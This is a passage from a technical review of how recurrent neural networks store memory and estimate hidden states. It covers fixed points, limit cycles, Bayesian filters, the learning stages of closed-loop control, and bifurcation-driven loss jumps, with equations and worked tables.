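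If noise pushes the state off its cycle, the state returns to it. Noise along the cycle permanently shifts the timing of a free-running oscillator, but in this task the reference oscillation corrects the shift. But this kind of memory needs separate cycles for different inputs. In *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020), different inputs led to the same cycle, so the network forgot which input it had received once its state converged.

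The task alone doesn't determine which of these mechanisms a network learns. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks to remember a cue over a delay. Some used slow points and others used limit cycles, although nothing in the task was periodic. Which mechanism a network learned depended on both the learning rate and the structure of the task.

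### When the tiger can move

So far the tiger has stayed put while the agent listens. Suppose instead that it moves to the other door with probability H before each sound. The agent's belief just before the sound is then

$$b' = (1-H)\,b + H\,(1-b),$$

and the sound adds or subtracts 1.73 from the log-odds of b′. The first step is linear in the probability and the second is linear in the log-odds, but neither scale makes both steps linear. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the exact update for the log-odds, which we can write as

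$$h_t = \psi(h_{t-1}) + 1.73\,x_t, \qquad \psi(h)=\log\frac{(1-H)e^{h}+H}{He^{h}+1-H}.$$

When h is near zero, ψ(h) is about (1 − 2H)h, so the total leaks. When h is large, ψ levels off at log[(1 − H)/H]. With H = 0.1 this ceiling is 2.20, which corresponds to a belief of 0.9. The belief carried forward can't exceed this because, however strong the past evidence, there is a 10% chance that the tiger has just moved.

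The table compares three running totals after ten left sounds followed by three right sounds. The last column shows a linear unit with a = 0.8, which matches the exact update near zero.

| Sounds so far | Exact, tiger never moves | Exact, H = 0.1 | Linear unit, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 left | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 left | 3.47 | 3.00 | 3.12 |
| 3 left | 5.20 | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| 10 left | 17.35 | 3.74 | 7.74 |
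| 10 left, 1 right | 15.61 | 0.27 | 4.46 |
| 10 left, 2 right | 13.88 | −1.52 | 1.83 |
| 10 left, 3 right | 12.14 | −2.87 | −0.27 |

After ten sounds from the left, an agent that assumes the tiger never moves would need eleven from the right to switch its estimate. The exact update needs two and the linear unit three. The linear unit is also overconfident after the ten left sounds, with a belief of 0.9996 where the exact update gives 0.977. A different leak would give different errors. Glaze and colleagues found that a leaky total approximates the exact rule well when each piece of evidence is weak, while a total with a ceiling does better when evidence is strong. A unit with a saturating activation function, such as tanh, can have both a leak and a ceiling. At H = 0.5, earlier sounds are useless, so the best estimate uses only the latest one.

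### How far a linear memory can go

With more than two hidden states, a network can keep one number per state, called a logit, whose exponential is proportional to the belief in that state. In logits, the Bayes filter becomes

$$w_t(s') = \log\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,e^{w_{t-1}(s)} + \log O(s',a,o).$$

The logarithm of a sum is not linear in general, but if every state has exactly one predecessor, the sum has a single term and the logarithm cancels the exponential. The update then moves each logit to the next state's position and adds the evidence from the observation. This is the simplest case of the exact linear filter that Zhao and colleagues constructed for deterministic transitions. If several states can lead to the same next state, their filter may also need recent observations and a count of the time steps. When the agent's actions determine the transitions, the matrix that moves the logits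 must depend on the last action. The result still holds if each action permutes the states.

Zhao and colleagues designed a second filter for environments that follow such a pattern except for occasional random jumps, whose probability is proportional to a small number ε. With P the matrix that moves the logits, and log O(o) the vector of evidence from the new observation, the filter is

$$w_t = (1-\delta)\,P\,w_{t-1} + \delta\,\log O(o_t).$$

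With a small δ, the filter averages out noisy observations but responds slowly to a jump. Zhao and colleagues prove that if δ goes to zero more slowly than ε, the filter's most likely state is almost always the true one when ε is small. If δ is a suitable constant divided by log(1/ε), the error rate is at most of order ε log(1/ε), the same order as for the exact nonlinear filter. They assume that every observation is possible in every recurring state and that the observations eventually distinguish those states.

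The guarantee covers which state has the largest logit, but not the probabilities. In the listening task, this filter's log-odds would start at zero and never exceed 1.73, a probability of 0.85, however many left sounds the agent heard. A later layer could rescale the log-odds, but an agent that needs accurate probabilities can't use them directly.

In a numerical test, the hidden state alternated between two values, failing to switch with probability ε, and observations were right 90% of the time. Choosing δ = √ε or 0.7/log(1/ε) made the error rate fall toward zero as ε shrank. With δ = 0 or ε², the filter adapted too slowly. With δ = 1, it used only the latest observation, which was wrong 10% of the time.

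Zhao and colleagues also built a game called RingWorld, with 12 positions on a ring. The agent moves one or two steps in either direction, sometimes slipping or overshooting, and receives noisy readings from four beacons. It has to stay on two goal positions and avoid three traps. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and gave some of them a ready-made filter as memory. Exact beliefs gave the best returns, but agents given the same information as raw logits learned slowly and unreliably, because the logits drifted toward ever larger negative numbers. So the format of a memory can affect learning even when the information is the same. The approximate filter's logits stay bounded, and agents using them learned quickly.

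A standard trainable linear layer needed 256 hidden units to match a trainable version of the approximate filter with 12. These comparisons show that linear memories can be good enough, but not that the standard layer learned to compute anything like these filters.

In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026), the policy reads two sets of numbers from the memory of RWKV, a recurrent architecture whose memory has a fixed size. One set represents the estimate and the other its uncertainty. The test task has a hidden label of +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus noise. The agent can wait, for a penalty of 0.05, or guess, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The noise level σ varies between episodes and is unknown to the agent. An observation x changes the log-odds that the label is +1 by 2x/σ², so a reading of 1 adds about 22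 when σ is 0.3 but only 1.4 when σ is 1.2. The agent therefore has to judge how noisy the episode is as well as keep a running mean.

The separate channel made little difference. Agents with it had an average return of 0.919, compared with 0.924 for agents with an ordinary recurrent summary. On episodes noisier than any in training, the averages were 0.650 and 0.643. Each design had three training runs, and both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The task was a weak test of memory, since an agent with no memory scored 0.909. The experiment used simple running statistics rather than a full RWKV network.

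### How researchers find fixed points

To find out which mechanism a trained network uses, researchers usually start with a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak published in 2013. They freeze the weights, set the input to zero, and search for hidden states that the update F barely changes. The search minimizes

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h,0)\rVert^2$$

by adjusting h. Because different starting points can lead to different solutions, the sentiment study started from many states that the network had visited while working. A fixed point has q = 0, and a slow point has a small q. Around each one, the researcher replaces the network with its linear approximation and reads off the eigenvalues. Those near 1 identify directions that could hold a memory, and those larger than 1 identify directions in which the state moves away.

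Too strict a cutoff for q can hide slow memory. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepted a fixed point only if an unnormalized version of q was below 10⁻¹⁰. For the linear unit with a = 0.99, that rule would accept only values of h within 0.001 of zero. A researcher might conclude that the unit has no memory, although it still retains half of a sound after 69 steps. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) looked for slow points as well as fixed points, starting from 10,000 hidden states. It required only that the state's own movement be small enough for the linear approximation to work.

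A list of fixed points describes a network under one particular input, because changing the input can change the dynamics. In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, some networks followed a limit cycle while a cue was off and moved toward a fixed point when the cue came on.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model, whose hidden states change at random and produce random outputs. The networks' only input was random noise. Without it, every network settled to a single fixed point, rather than having a stable fixed point for each of the Markov model's hidden states. With noise, the network's state moved around closed orbits, lingering in slow regions that corresponded to different outputs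 and crossing quickly between them.

In the network that imitated a two-state model, two groups of three units triggered the crossings. Larger groups accumulated the input noise until it activated one of these triplets, which pushed the state out of its slow region. Silencing the triplets trapped the network where it was, and doubling their activity made it overshoot. The network's current region thus acts as a memory that lasts until enough noise builds up, and noise also keeps the mechanism running. Early in training, the network had only the fixed point. This then became unstable and the orbits appeared, one of several cases in which such structures emerge abruptly. These networks generate random sequences and don't infer a hidden state from observations, so the study doesn't show how an agent updates a belief. But it shows that a search with the input set to zero can miss the structure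 that matters.

### Memory shared with the environment

An agent's inputs depend on its own actions, so setting those inputs to zero can remove part of its memory. Suppose an agent sees an arrow at the entrance to a corridor, moves to the wall on the side the arrow points to, and follows that wall to a junction where it has to turn the same way. Once the agent is at the wall, its network can discard the arrow's direction, because each observation shows which wall is nearby. The network then has no memory of the arrow in the sense used so far, but the agent's position in the corridor still stores the direction.

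*Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) describes a related difficulty. Its agents never stayed in one place, so the researchers had to feed the network the average of all four actions to make it settle.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, instead studied the network and the environment as one system, whose state includes the hidden state and the agent's surroundings. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba (a newer recurrent architecture) on mazes and on arcade-style games from the Procgen collection. Some agents learned by PPO and others by evolution strategies, which use no gradients. In the mazes, the agent saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. The maze stayed the same within each trial, and whenever the agent reached the goal, it returned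 to the start with its hidden state intact.

Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced a closed loop. The state usually returned to the loop after a small disturbance, while disturbances in untrained networks grew. The loops alone aren't surprising, because an agent that repeats a route keeps receiving the same observations. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that repeating inputs will pull the hidden states into a single loop if the update always brings nearby states closer together.

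In the first of two more informative tests, the researchers replayed the observations from one route to a trained network, starting it from 100,000 random hidden states. The network settled into many different loops, so the loop it is on can carry information that the current observations don't. Only some loops produced the actions needed to generate those observations. In a real maze, the other loops would break down, because the agent would leave the route and see something else. Whether a loop lasts therefore depends on the maze as well as the network.

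In the second test, they took hidden states from agents that had already learned a maze and transplanted them into agents just starting the maze. These agents typically settled on the best route in about 50 steps instead of about 250. The benefit remained when they kept only the directions in the hidden state most closely correlated with the shape of the route and randomized the rest. Randomizing only those directions removed it. The hidden state did store information that the agent used, and the layout of the maze helped preserve that information.

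The pattern was weaker in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving objects, where the hidden state often took much longer to settle after a disturbance. All the tasks had repeated episodes, which encourage loops, and Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that agents in continuing tasks may use fixed points or chaotic dynamics instead. In either kind of task, how long a memory lasts can depend on the eigenvalues of the agent and environment together, which may differ from those of the network alone.

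## Three stages of learning in a solvable control task

In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) tracked the eigenvalues of the combined system of agent and environment during training, on a task simple enough to analyze by hand. A recurrent network has to bring a moving mass to rest at a target, but it sees only the mass's position. The network first learns a rule that uses only the current position. During a long plateau, it then develops an estimate of velocity, and finally it learns to use that estimate well.

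### The task and two ways to train

The mass moves along a line, with position p and velocity v. At each step the network applies a force u:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t.$$

The target is p = 0 and v = 0. Each episode lasts 50 steps and starts from a random position and velocity, both between −2 and 2. The loss is the average of p² + v² over the episode. Control problems usually also penalize the use of force, but Ger and Barak left this penalty out of their main experiments. When they added it, the final motion settled more slowly, but the same stages of learning still appeared.

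Velocity cannot be determined from a single position. A mass at p = 1 may be moving toward the target or away from it, and the two cases require different forces. Because the task has no noise, two successive positions are enough. Their difference is the velocity one step ago, and adding the force just applied gives the current velocity. The task therefore requires memory and an estimate of a hidden variable, but the network, unlike the listening agent, never has to weigh one possible state against another.

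The network has 100 units:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + m\,p_t), \qquad u_t = z\cdot h_t,$$

where m holds the input weights, W the recurrent weights and z the output weights. The recurrent weights start out small, so an untrained network has almost no memory.

In closed-loop training, each force moves the mass and so changes the network's next input. Ger and Barak trained this network by policy gradient, which adjusts the weights in the direction that most improves performance. They calculated that direction from the equations of motion, whereas most reinforcement-learning agents have to estimate it from sampled rewards.

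Ger and Barak also trained a second network open-loop, with the same architecture and initial weights. During training, this network received random, uncorrelated inputs instead of controlling a mass, and it learned to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network that had already mastered the task. They tested both networks on the real task throughout training.

### Agent and environment in one matrix

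For the analysis, Ger and Barak replaced tanh with a linear function. The mass's state x = (p, v) and the hidden state h then evolve together:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1}\\ h_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = P\begin{pmatrix} x_t\\ h_t\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P=\begin{pmatrix} A & Bz^\top\\ mCA & W\end{pmatrix},$$

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

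The top row of P describes how the mass moves and how the network's force affects it. The bottom row describes how the observed position and the network's own recurrence affect the network. If every eigenvalue of P has a modulus below 1, the mass comes to rest at the target. If any modulus is above 1, errors grow.

With 100 units, P has 102 rows and columns. To simplify it, Ger and Barak held the input weights fixed and assumed that W has rank one, so W = c dᵀ for two vectors c and d. Such a matrix reads the hidden state along d and writes the result along c. The assumption is reasonable because the recurrent weights of their fully trained networks had one eigenvalue far from all the others. After the first step, the hidden state is then a combination of just two directions, h = p m + n c. The first coefficient is the current position, and the second, n, is a memory of earlier positions:

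$$n_{t+1} = (d\cdot m)\,p_t + (d\cdot c)\,n_t, \qquad u_t = (z\cdot m)\,p_t + (z\cdot c)\,n_t.$$

Four overlaps between weight vectors now determine everything that happens within an episode. The input-output overlap s = z·m sets how strongly the current position drives the force, and r = d·c sets how long the memory lasts. The other two, d·m and z·c, set how strongly the network writes to its memory and how strongly it reads from it. They affect the eigenvalues only through their product, q. Apart from some zeros, the eigenvalues are the solutions of a cubic equation, which we can write as

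$$(\lambda - r)\left[(\lambda-1)^2 - s\right] = q.$$

### Stage 1: a spring with no brake

The loss falls quickly at first, while the recurrent weights hardly change. With q near zero, the eigenvalues that matter for the mass are

$$\lambda = 1 \pm \sqrt{s},$$

and the network applies a force u = s p. If s is positive, the force pushes the mass away from the target, and one eigenvalue is larger than 1. If s is negative, the force pulls the mass back like a spring. The eigenvalues are then complex, with modulus √(1 + |s|), which is also larger than 1. The mass reaches the target at high speed, where the rule applies no force, and starts to slow down only after passing it. Each swing is wider than the last.

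Take s = −0.04. The eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, with modulus √1.04 ≈ 1.02. In the linear idealization, errors grow about 2.7-fold over 50 steps and about 18,000-fold over 500. Whether this is a good rule depends on how long the episode lasts, as the expected losses for three overlaps show:

| Input-output overlap s | Largest modulus | Average loss over 50 steps | Average loss over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
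| 0.04 | 1.20 | 50 million | about 10⁷⁸ |
| 0 (no force) | 1.00 | 1,150 | 110,000 |
| −0.04 | 1.02 | 52 | 300 million |

In a 50-step episode, the weak spring cuts the loss more than twentyfold compared with doing nothing, because a mass left alone coasts far in 50 steps. Over 500 steps, the same spring produces a loss about 2,700 times that of doing nothing. So a network trained on short episodes can greatly reduce its loss with an unstable rule, and that loss is a poor predictor of what would happen if the episode continued.

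The table also shows that the loss is asymmetric around s = 0, with a push away from the target giving a far higher loss than a pull of the same strength. Ger and Barak started many networks with different overlaps, and all ended this stage with a small negative s. A loss calculated from s alone closely matched the measured loss. They also showed that the best overlap for this kind of rule approaches zero as episodes get longer.

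### Stage 2: a plateau while memory forms

The loss then stops falling for a long time. To see what the network is missing, suppose that its memory lasts one step (r = 0), with s = −0.14 and q = 0.10. The force is

$$u_t = -0.14\,p_t + 0.10\,p_{t-1} = -0.04\,p_t - 0.10\,(p_t - p_{t-1}).$$

The first term is the same weak spring as before. The second opposes the mass's recent motion, as friction would. The mass still oscillates, but the largest modulus is now 0.97, so an error shrinks to about a fifth of its size over 50 steps.

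A network has to change several things at once to get there. Since q is a product, writing to the memory has no effect until the network also reads from it, and vice versa. This helps explain why the recurrent weights barely move in stage 1.

Early and late parts of the episode also favor opposite changes. In the linear model, the expected loss at step 3 is proportional to

$$(1+s)^2 + (3+s)^2 + (2s+q)^2 + (1+3s+q)^2.$$

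Without memory, the loss at step 3 is smallest when s is about −0.47. A spring that stiff lowers this loss by about 30% compared with no force, but it multiplies errors about 14,000-fold by step 50. Loss at the end of the episode is lowest when s is close to zero. In the complex plane, the eigenvalues without memory lie on the vertical line through 1. Improving short-term control moves them along this line away from the real axis, and improving long-term behavior moves them back. Neither change can make the system stable, because the line touches the unit circle only at 1 and only memory can move the eigenvalues left into the circle.

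Ger and Barak reproduced the inward path that the dominant eigenvalue takes in the trained networks by minimizing a weighted mixture of its size, which governs long-term stability, and the loss at step 3. They had first expected long-term stability alone to explain this stage, but gradient descent on the eigenvalue's size alone moved it straight down toward the real axis. Minimizing only the loss at step 3 moved it straight up.

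They then tested the explanation by training networks from the same starting weights on episodes of different lengths. The eigenvalue rose with shorter episodes and fell with longer ones, as expected from the mixture. This is good evidence that the conflict shapes learning, because episode length changes how much the late steps count without changing the network or the mass.

The inward path also zigzags. Training repeatedly makes the output weights too negative, which improves the start of the episode but makes the end diverge, and then overcorrects. The zigzag depends on the training algorithm as well as the task. Ger and Barak used plain stochastic gradient descent. When they switched to Adam, which averages recent gradients, the zigzag disappeared, and the plateau became shorter or, in some settings, disappeared too.

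To follow the full nonlinear network, they fitted a simple rule to its behavior at each point in training:

$$u \approx -k_1 p - k_2 v.$$

k₁ and k₂ are the network's effective feedback gains. The mass is stable under this rule only if 0 < k₁ < k₂ < 2 + k₁/2. A network that ignores velocity has k₂ = 0, so no value of k₁ stabilizes the mass. The plateau ended just as the fitted gains entered the stable region.

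Ger and Barak call this stage "building a world model". The fitted gains show that the force comes to depend on velocity, which the network never receives as an input, so the network has memory and an estimate of a hidden variable. The evidence that it has more than this is weak. In the example above, the network compares two positions and never uses the force it has just applied, so its estimate of velocity is one step out of date, yet the mass still comes to rest. Stable control therefore doesn't show that the network could predict how velocity would change under a force it has not yet applied.

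### Stage 3: better use of the estimate

Once the joint system is stable, the loss drops again and the mass moves to the target quickly, without oscillating. In the one-step example, the network could now use a stronger spring and much stronger friction, such as

$$u_t = -0.10\,p_t - 0.40\,(p_t - p_{t-1}).$$

The largest modulus falls to 0.80, so an error shrinks to 1% of its size in about 21 steps, compared with about 144 for the stage 2 controller. The third, real eigenvalue rises from 0.11 to 0.62. Ger and Barak saw the same pattern in trained networks, where this eigenvalue was small during the plateau and began to influence behavior in stage 3. The two fitted gains could then only approximate the motion.

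Directly training the four overlaps reproduced the full network's loss in this stage, which was not guaranteed because a gradient step on the overlaps differs from a gradient step on thousands of weights. The conflict between early and late steps also continued. From one training epoch to the next, performance usually improved in either the early or the late part of the episode and worsened in the other.

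### Why the imitating network gets worse first

At first, the open-loop network improves on the real task much as its twin does. Its loss on that task then rises to a sharp peak before falling to a low value, but its training loss shows no sign of trouble. Over training, the imitation error falls by only about one order of magnitude, while the loss on the real task falls by about four.

A small calculation shows how imitation can favor a dangerous rule. The teacher is the stage 3 controller above, rewritten as −0.50 pₜ + 0.40 pₜ₋₁, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The student's squared error is then the sum of the squared differences between its two coefficients and the teacher's.

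| Student's rule | Imitation error | Errors on the real task after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.41 | The mass coasts |
| −0.04 pₜ | 0.37 | Grow 2.7-fold |
| −0.50 pₜ | 0.16 | Grow 25,000-fold |
| −0.50 pₜ + 0.40 pₜ₋₁ | 0 | Shrink about 60,000-fold |

A student with weak recurrent weights can quickly cut its imitation error by more than half by copying the teacher's direct response to the current position, but this makes it far worse at the real task. Its performance recovers when it learns the part of the teacher's response that depends on memory. Ger and Barak suggest a similar cause for the peak. Early in open-loop training, nothing penalizes long-term instability, so the output weights can grow before the network has the memory it needs to use them safely. In closed-loop training, the output weights grow later, once the recurrent weights support an estimate of velocity.

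The two networks started from identical weights and ended with similar gains, but followed very different paths during training. Researchers who study a network trained by imitation can therefore get the order of learning wrong if they assume it also holds for an agent acting in its environment.

### Tracking several frequencies

Ger and Barak tried a harder task, in which a network moves a cursor in two dimensions to follow a target. The target's motion is a sum of sine waves, at 0.1 and 0.3 cycles per second along one axis and 0.2 and 0.4 along the other. The network receives the positions of the cursor and the target, and sets the cursor's acceleration. Each episode lasts 30 seconds, or 300 steps.

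The closed-loop network's loss fell and leveled off several times, and each fall came as the network learned to follow the next higher frequency. The eigenvalues of its recurrent weights changed at the same points. During the first plateau, its tracking of the slowest wave worsened temporarily while it learned the second, so here too the plateau involved a trade-off. These plateaus appeared even though Ger and Barak used Adam for this task.

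The open-loop network's loss again peaked, and the network then improved more evenly on all the frequencies. This comparison is less clean than the first because random inputs did not produce a working student, so Ger and Barak instead used positions from episodes in which the teacher controlled the cursor.

Ger and Barak also compared the closed-loop network with people, using data from a 2025 experiment by Chen Avraham and Firas Mawase. Participants tracked a similar target while the experimenters mirror-reversed the effect of their hand movements. Both the people and the network learned the low frequencies first. Ger and Barak suggest that they share a bias toward low frequencies, but the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only four frequencies and uses different learning criteria and time scales for people and the network. People may also find fast targets harder for reasons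 that don't apply to the network, such as delays in vision and movement.

### What changes when there is no feedback

Most exact theories of how recurrent networks learn leave out the environment, using linear networks whose inputs are random and don't depend on the network's outputs. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) trained such networks to output a running total of their inputs that fades at a rate c\*. The smaller c\* is, the longer the network must remember its inputs.

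When the initial weights are small, learning has two phases. In the first, the input and output weights align with each other and grow, and the recurrent weights begin to strengthen the same direction. In the second, a single eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves toward the value that gives the right rate of forgetting. The first phase takes longer when the initial weights are smaller, in proportion to the logarithm of one over their size.

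The second phase can end very suddenly. In a simplified version with the input and output weights held fixed, and a target that never fades, the network's own rate of forgetting after a fraction f of the learning time is

$$c = c_0\,(1-f)^{1/3}.$$

Halfway through, the memory lasts only 1.26 times as long as it did at the start. It lasts 2.2 times as long after 90% of the time and 4.6 times as long after 99%, then becomes unlimited in the last 1%. So a plateau followed by rapid improvement can occur without feedback or a conflict between objectives, and nonlinear networks can also produce this pattern in other ways. A plateau in an agent's training curve is weak evidence for the conflict that Ger and Barak describe, and their test with different episode lengths provides much stronger evidence.

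When the initial weights are large, the network may already have modes that decay at about the right rate. Bordelon and colleagues found that it can then learn the task by recombining these modes, with almost no change to its recurrent weights. For a very large network in this regime, they proved that this works exactly when c\* lies within a certain range around 1, which widens as the initial weights get larger. Someone looking for a new eigenvalue during training would not find one in this case, even though the network had learned to remember.

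The eigenvalues follow more complicated paths during training when the memory to be learned is more complicated. When a network starts from very small weights and learns a fading oscillation, it first grows two real eigenvalues, which then collide and become a complex pair. When it has to learn three different rates of forgetting, the eigenvalues collide and separate several times, and Bordelon and colleagues could not derive their paths.

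The content of the data affects what the network learns first. Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that give an answer at the end of a sequence. Along each independent direction, the network's response to an input i steps before the end is k bⁱ, where k combines the input and output weights and b is the recurrent weight. The loss is the sum of squared differences between these responses and the correlations sᵢ in the data:

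$$\sum_i \left(s_i - k\,b^{\,i}\right)^2.$$

The network learns strong correlations first. It also learns recent inputs before earlier ones, because the learning signal from earlier inputs fades when b is below 1. This fits stage 1 of the control task, where the network learns to respond to the current position before it remembers earlier positions.

If the latest input is much more informative than the rest and the network can't fit both, it may lose its recurrence altogether. Proca and colleagues found a sharp switch between the recurrent and non-recurrent solutions as the balance in the data changed. They also showed that zero training error doesn't guarantee good performance on longer sequences. They trained one network to add four inputs and another to average them. The first also worked on sequences of 100, but the second had learned to divide by four, so its answer on a sequence of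 100 would be 25 times too large.

The training algorithm also affects where learning can stop. Williams, Payeur and Lajoie (2026), in *Dynamics and Representation Structure of Local Approximations to Gradient-Based Learning*, compared the places in weight space where learning would stop under full backpropagation through time and under a truncated version that follows an error back only one step. For both algorithms, these include an unstable set where the input and output weights are zero. Networks with small initial weights start near this set, which can delay learning. A third algorithm, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, has no such set, but it allows only low-rank changes to the recurrent weights.

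The networks in these theories have no internal noise. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) adds noise to the units in a setup like that of Bordelon and colleagues. The weights then align with the least noisy directions, so the solution depends less on the random starting weights. The input weights also grow larger than the output weights, because a strong input and a weak readout reduce the effect of the noise.

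Too much noise can eliminate the memory. With the input and output weights fixed at 1 and a noise level σ², the best rate of forgetting is

$$c = \frac{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}{2-\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\;c_*.$$

At σ² = 1 the best network forgets 2.4 times as fast as the task requires. At σ² = 3 its forgetting rate becomes infinite, so it has no memory. If the input and output weights can change but training penalizes large weights, enough noise instead drives the network's response to zero. A network may therefore fail to develop a memory, even when the task rewards remembering, because keeping one would add more error than it removes.

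All these theories assume that inputs are uncorrelated over time. Feedback breaks that assumption because successive positions of the mass are strongly correlated and depend on the weights that the theory is meant to describe.

The same difficulty appears when the agent can't adjust its actions during an episode. In *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026), Vastola and Rajan studied an agent that is told at the start of each episode how a target will move, then commits to a complete sequence of movements. The reward depends on the final distance to the target, the effort, and in some versions the distance during the movement. The agent learns by trial and error from the total reward.

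In the version without the distance along the way, the average learning process splits into independent parts. Let g be the weight on reaching the target, and let a be a number that depends on how heavily effort is penalized. The error in the final position shrinks at a rate proportional to a + g, and every other feature of the path improves at a rate proportional to a. If a is 0.1 and g is 1, the agent learns where to finish 11 times as fast as it learns how to get there efficiently. The parts are also learned in a clear order here, but one doesn't have to get worse for another to improve. The agent sees everything it needs at the start, so it has no hidden variable to estimate.

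Vastola and Rajan chose this open-loop design because feedback makes later positions depend in a complicated way on earlier ones, and therefore on the weights that produced them. Ger and Barak made feedback tractable by limiting their equations to a linear network with rank-one recurrence, one hidden variable and no noise. Their tanh networks went through the same three stages.

The loss in their task is also unusually informative because it includes the velocity, which the network can't see, and indicates at every step how far the mass is from the target. An agent that receives a reward only when it reaches the target might get no useful signal for most of its early training. The listening agent faces a similar problem, since its large rewards come only when it opens a door. Neither theory shows whether an agent trained on such infrequent rewards would go through the same stages.

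## Why memory often appears abruptly in nonlinear networks

In the control task, the loss depends on the hidden velocity at every step. Many memory tasks give a network much less to learn from, because a cue appears once and affects the loss only 50 or 100 steps later. Nonlinear networks trained on such tasks often barely improve for a long time, then learn most of the task quickly. One reason is that the learning signal fades as it propagates back to the cue. Another is that a small change in a weight can completely change what a nonlinear network can store.

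### Fading signals and new stable states

The factors that backpropagation through time multiplies together are the Jacobians of the update, one for each step back:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-k}} = J_t\,J_{t-1}\cdots J_{t-k+1}.$$

For a single linear unit, each Jacobian is just the recurrent weight a, so the product over k steps is aᵏ. Over 50 steps, the product is about 0.005 when a = 0.9, 0.6 when a = 0.99 and 117 when a = 1.1. The memory of a unit with a = 0.9 must lengthen, but the gradient signal that would lengthen it is less than a hundredth as strong as for a unit with a = 0.99.

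The nonlinear unit h′ = tanh(2h) can hold one bit because it has a stable state on each side of zero. If a weight w replaces the 2, both states exist only when w is above 1. Below that, the only fixed point is zero, and everything the unit stores fades. A qualitative change like this, when a parameter passes a critical value, is called a bifurcation. The last column of the table gives the derivative across 50 steps for a unit resting in a stable state.

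| Recurrent weight w | Stable states | What happens to a stored bit | Derivative across 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | Halves in about 7 steps | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0 | Halves in about 69 steps | 0.6 |
| 1.01 | ±0.17 | Lasts | 0.4 |
| 1.10 | ±0.50 | Lasts | 0.00005 |
| 2.00 | ±0.96 | Lasts | 10⁻³⁹ |

Raising w from 0.99 to 1.01 turns a fading memory into a permanent one, and the learning signal is strong only near the critical value w = 1. At w = 2, the unit stores its bit reliably because it shrinks disturbances to the stored state, but this also shrinks the derivative. When the unit's state is near zero, a tiny difference instead roughly doubles at each step and determines which stable state the unit will reach. The same network can therefore have vanishing gradients from some states and exploding gradients from others.

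### Jumps that destroy what a network has learned

Kenji Doya pointed out in 1992 that a network with a single unit can go through a bifurcation during training, and that its loss may then jump. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues proved a link between bifurcations and gradients for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The state space of such a network divides into regions, and the network is linear within each one.

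In one type of bifurcation, a stable state moves off to infinity. For example, a unit that follows h′ = ah + 1 has a stable state at 1/(1 − a) when a is between 0 and 1. Its derivative with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)². Raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the state from 10 to 100 and raises the derivative from 100 to 10,000. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss always diverges at such a bifurcation. They also proved that the gradient vanishes when a stable fixed point or cycle collides with the boundary between two linear regions and changes its behavior or disappears.

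To find such events in larger networks, they wrote an algorithm called SCYFI. It starts with a random guess about which regions a cycle passes through and solves linear equations for the cycle's points. If the points fall in other regions, those regions become the next guess. The number of guesses grows exponentially with the cycle's length in an exhaustive search, but it grew only about linearly for SCYFI in small networks.

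They used SCYFI on a network trained to reproduce the voltage of a rodent's brain cell. The network was already producing realistic spikes when a stable state diverged to infinity and the loss jumped, so the network suddenly lost an ability it had learned. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, studied an 81-neuron network that had no error signal and learned by strengthening connections between neurons with similar activity. They found that each memory was a stable state that appeared in one bifurcation and could disappear in another.

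A training method called generalized teacher forcing can prevent the runaway type. At each step it replaces a fraction α of the network's state with a state inferred from the data, which multiplies every Jacobian by 1 − α. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that if the norms of the two recurrent weight matrices add up to r > 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 rules out this bifurcation. For r = 1.25, this guarantee requires α above 0.2. In one example, ordinary training produced several sharp jumps in the loss, while training with α = 0.1 produced a smooth curve. But the method needs data that reveal what the hidden state should be, so it suits a network that imitates a recorded signal better than an agent that has to develop its own memory.

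### Search and comprehension

*Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues, 2025) studied jumps that improve performance. In the main task, a network receives a stream of random numbers, and a second input marks two of them. After 40 steps, the network must output the sum of the marked numbers. The network improved little during an initial "search phase", and then its accuracy rose abruptly at the start of a "comprehension phase". The search phase lasted 120 epochs in one 40-unit network and about 2,500 in another.

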